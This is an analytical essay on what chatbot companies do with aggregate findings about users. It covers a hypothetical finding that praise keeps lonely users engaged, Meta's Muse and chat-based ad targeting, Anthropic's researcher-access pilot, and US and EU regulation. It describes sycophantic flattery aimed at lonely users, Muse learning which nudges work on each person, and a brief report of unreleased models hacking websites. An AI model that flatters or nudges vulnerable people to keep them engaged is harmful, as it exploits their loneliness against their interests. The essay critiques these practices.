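Suppose an analyst at a chatbot company has a model read 250,000 conversations and judge whether each user seems lonely and whether the chatbot has just praised them. Software then counts the messages each user sends afterward. The company learns that users who seem lonely send an average of 12 further messages after praise and 7 after other replies, while other users send about 6 in both cases.

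The safety team could have the chatbot compliment users less late at night and ask about a friend they have mentioned. The team would first need to run an A/B test to check that praise is what keeps users chatting. If the safeguard works, people will chat less. If the company has a goal like OpenAI's 5% increase in daily users, someone senior may have to accept missing that goal.

The product team could run the same test with the same two versions and release the one with more praise. It would not need to know which users are lonely, since it could add praise for everybody. A sycophancy test might catch this if the company lets a failed test block a release, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update. But the test might well miss a sincere-sounding compliment at the point where people usually say goodnight.

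The advertising team would see a moment when people keep reading as a good time to show an ad, and a dating app would probably pay extra to reach lonely users. The main obstacle is the company's own advertising rules. The policy team, which deals with lawmakers, could offer the finding as evidence for a law on companion chatbots or leave it out of a briefing on how chatbots comfort the lonely. The company generally has no duty to volunteer the finding unless an authority has demanded the documents.

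Meta already collects lessons of this kind through Muse, a personal assistant released in September 2026 that can read a user's email and messages. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the assistant's internal instructions, which tell it to work out what each user wants and which prompts work on them. The instructions include the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer, but the instructions direct agents to remove names and share what they have learned, such as when nudges are most persuasive. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the overall product, and says it does not share Muse data with its advertising system.

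Removing names protects the users whose conversations Meta learned from, but not the users it applies the lesson to. Knowing that people respond to nudges after 10 p.m. could help Muse remind someone to take a pill, or get them to open the app once more before bed. It is unclear from the instructions which of these uses Meta intends.

### Where purpose limits stop

Purpose limitation is the rule that a company that collects data for one purpose may not freely use it for another. The GDPR's version covers Ruth's log because the log is personal data. But the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, and it allows companies, with safeguards, to compile statistics from data they collected for something else. Its preamble says that such statistics should not be used to support decisions about any particular person.

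A developer that used the invented finding to praise every user would not have to guess anything about any individual, so purpose limitation would hardly restrict it. If it praised only lonely users, it would have to guess who is lonely, and the GDPR would apply again. But a safety team that wanted to protect only lonely users would have to make the same guess. The rule therefore restricts targeted protection about as much as targeted exploitation, and restricts both more than a growth campaign that praises everyone.

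Developers could fill this gap with internal rules, but the rules they disclose, such as Anthropic's limits on human review, mostly concern who may read chats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta do not appear to have published comparable rules on which employees may run aggregate analyses or what they may do with the results. Anthropic's threat model for outside research explicitly excludes the company's internal use of the same tool.

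Privacy policies are too broad to help much. An undated version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, which may not be the current one, lists research, product improvement and marketing among the company's purposes, and allows it to use aggregated data to "study user behavior". These terms would permit both the safeguard and the growth campaign.

Sharing some findings between teams is clearly useful. When the outside studies in 2026 found violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passed the aggregated data to its safety staff, which it describes as standard practice. Few users would object, although none of them were chatting to help Anthropic enforce its rules.

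### Advertising based on chats

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and ads they see on its apps. Meta (2025) gives the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. The data includes prompts, replies and users' feedback on the AI, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. MacRumors (2025) reported that users could opt out only by avoiding the AI. At launch, the change did not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

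Meta says it does not show people ads based on chats about their health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership. Loneliness is not on the list. It might count as health if a man mentions depression, but probably not if he writes that he has nobody to eat with on Sundays. Meta's announcement also does not extend the promise to the posts and videos Meta recommends, which could do as much as ads to keep him on the app.

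Christy Harris, Meta's privacy and data-policy manager, said that people already assumed their chats were used to target ads, according to Fortune (2025). Users may have assumed this, but that does not mean they agreed to it. In a letter announced by the privacy organisation EPIC (2025), a coalition of 36 advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to stop Meta's plan to use chats this way. They relied partly on an existing FTC order that forbids Meta to misrepresent how private it keeps users' information. EPIC points out that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but did not disclose the advertising use until two years later.

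That is close to a purpose limitation argument, made under American law. It would be stronger if Meta had used older chats, but the company said it would use only conversations from December 16 onwards, and it went ahead on schedule.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It promised that the ads would not influence answers and that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The promise about time is relevant to the finding about praise, but it doesn't cover how often people return. The internal goal from October 2025 concerned the number of daily users, so OpenAI could keep its promise and still use praise to bring lonely people back every evening.

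Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, from February 2026, promised to keep Claude free of ads, partly because advertising would create an incentive to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return. Without ads in Claude, no advertising team needs to learn about its users, and the product team has less reason to maximise use. The product team still has some reason to do so, because a company that relies on subscriptions wants people to renew. Anthropic also left open the possibility of reconsidering, but said it would explain its reasons if it did.

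### The argument for limits, and what is wrong with it

The case for controlling what developers do with their findings goes roughly like this:

1. The developer alone holds the data.
2. It chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish.
3. Its commercial interests can conflict with its users' interests.
4. Users therefore need limits on how the company uses its findings, and outsiders who can check.

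The first premise is slightly too strong. Researchers have public collections such as WildChat and can recruit volunteers, and TIME learned about Muse's shared lessons from files that any Muse user can open. But Anthropic says a handful of labs hold the data on real use, and outsiders cannot run experiments on ChatGPT's own users.

Developers sometimes publish findings that embarrass them, which counts against the second premise. OpenAI explained its mistakes with GPT-4o at some length, and Anthropic researchers reported that users gave high ratings to conversations that might harm them. Outsiders still cannot tell what a company has left out. Developers can reply that every business keeps some research to itself, and that competitors would copy a finding about what makes users stay. This is a reasonable objection to forced publication, but a weak one to inspection by an auditor bound to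 secrecy.

A duty to publish could also discourage companies from studying their users. If a developer's own study found that praise from its chatbot kept lonely users up at night, those users' lawyers would want the study as evidence, and a company that had never studied the question would be safer in court. A rule that requires disclosure should therefore also require certain measurements, so that companies gain nothing by avoiding them.

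As for the third premise, companies and users often want the same thing. But the lonely users in the example stay because of the praise, so the company may never see them leave, even if the praise harms them.

A practical objection to this conclusion is that limits would slow down safety work. If a company kept its safety team's findings from the product team, the people who control how much the chatbot praises users would never hear that it flatters them too much. If OpenAI had needed a committee's permission to change GPT-4o's instructions, the flattering version would have stayed in use longer.

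It seems better to restrict how a developer uses what it learns about its users than to restrict the knowledge itself. For example, anyone at the company could be free to reduce the model's praise immediately, while a release that gained most of its extra use from people who seem lonely would need approval from someone without a growth target. Restricting knowledge would also be hard to enforce, because an analyst who moves from the safety team to the growth team will remember a simple finding about praise even if the company locks the database.

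When a company tests its changes, it leaves records of how it uses what it learns from users. For each A/B test, it normally knows who launched it, what differed between the versions and which measure decided the outcome. An outside auditor could review those records without reading any chats. This would avoid most of the privacy risk of giving more people access to conversations, which is a serious objection to wider access because each additional recipient could leak the data. The audit would miss changes the company released without a test, and it would work only if the auditor could see all the tests, including any the company would prefer not to discuss.

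### What Anthropic let outsiders do

Anthropic's pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR is the main example of a developer opening its usage data to outside questions. Anthropic chose groups with expertise it lacked, but it also already knew them and trusted them to tolerate a rough first attempt. It paid for the analyses of Claude data and ran them on its own servers. Each group chose its own questions, which Anthropic helped phrase for the tool and checked for legal and privacy problems. Anthropic says it did not steer them towards flattering results.

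The agreements allowed Anthropic to review the groups' work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. It had no say over anything else, so the groups were free to publish findings it would dislike. They had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections, all about how the drafts described its tool.

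Before handing over the data, staff read every cluster description and withheld a small part:

| Group | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the badly worded facet that Anthropic removed entirely. Anthropic says the other redactions covered only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, and that it told the researchers the reason each time. Withholding those descriptions is sensible. The withheld Stanford clusters were more than twice the average size, so the redactions were a larger share of conversations than of clusters, but both shares were modest, at under 5%.

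Two of the four grounds could cause trouble in a less friendly partnership. "Confidential information" might cover almost anything about the business, and a dispute over accuracy could delay a damaging paper. Anthropic does not report using either ground that way, and in its threat model it explicitly classes unflattering findings as research results. It gives the example of many users wanting advice on cheating on their partners, a finding that is more embarrassing for the users than for Anthropic.

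Under these terms, an outside group could have discovered and published, for example, that lonely users stay longest after praise. The group could not have found out whether Anthropic already knew this, or whether a product team was using it. All three studies examined how people use Claude and how Claude behaves, not what Anthropic does with its own findings. Business customers' conversations were also excluded.

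Anthropic calls the pilot slow and expensive. It has invited other researchers to say what they would like to study, but it is still deciding whether it can expand the programme. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the company could end it after a result it disliked.

### What American authorities can demand

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception is the easier charge when a company has made a promise. If OpenAI tells users that it does not optimise for time spent, and a growth team then uses praise to keep them chatting longer, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. Without a promise, the agency would need to prove unfairness, which requires substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Lonely users cannot easily avoid a technique they do not know about, but proving substantial harm from a few compliments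 would be difficult.

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). Anthropic was not among them. The commissioners voted 3–0 to send the orders, in which the FTC asks, among other things, how the companies use or share personal information from chats and how they make money from engagement. The FTC used a power meant for studies and does not seem to have published its findings yet. A similar study of social media companies took almost four years.

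The FTC sent subpoenas with a different focus to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, after unreleased models hacked websites. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each runs to more than 50 pages. Most of the requests it describes concern security incidents and safeguards, though the FTC also wants marketing materials and documents on privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC is still gathering evidence, and it could well finish without learning how either company uses its findings about engagement.

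In June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena about advertising, user engagement and retention, and the handling of health data (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*). *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the coalition behind the subpoena includes 42 attorneys general and that the subpoena also covers sycophancy. An internal analysis of which users stay after being praised would presumably fall within those requests. OpenAI said it would engage constructively.

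On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They argue that the company built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children, and it introduced a version for teenagers in August. It wants industry-wide rules. Courts have not yet tested the states' claims.

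Such cases can change a product, but they can take years, while a company can test a new way of praising people in a week. The states sued Meta in 2023, and the trial over teenagers' addiction to social media ended in August 2026, when Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

### Laws on engagement and research access

The first version of California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement, and the law that took effect in January 2026 would not stop a company from using praise to keep a lonely adult talking. It does require companies to tell users that a chatbot is an AI if they might think it is human, to have a procedure for users who express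 suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if it distorts people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A regulator might accept isolation as a social situation, but an extra hour of chat a night would probably not count as significant harm unless it led to something worse.

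Europe has gone further than the United States on research access. No US federal law appears to give researchers a right to developers' usage data. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to the public. National regulators decide which researchers qualify. A company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to make them. In Anthropic's pilot, by contrast, the company had the final say over what data to share. Legislators wrote the Act with social media and search in mind, so it covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service. The Commission's 2025 rules for these requests include A/B test results as an example of data researchers can request.
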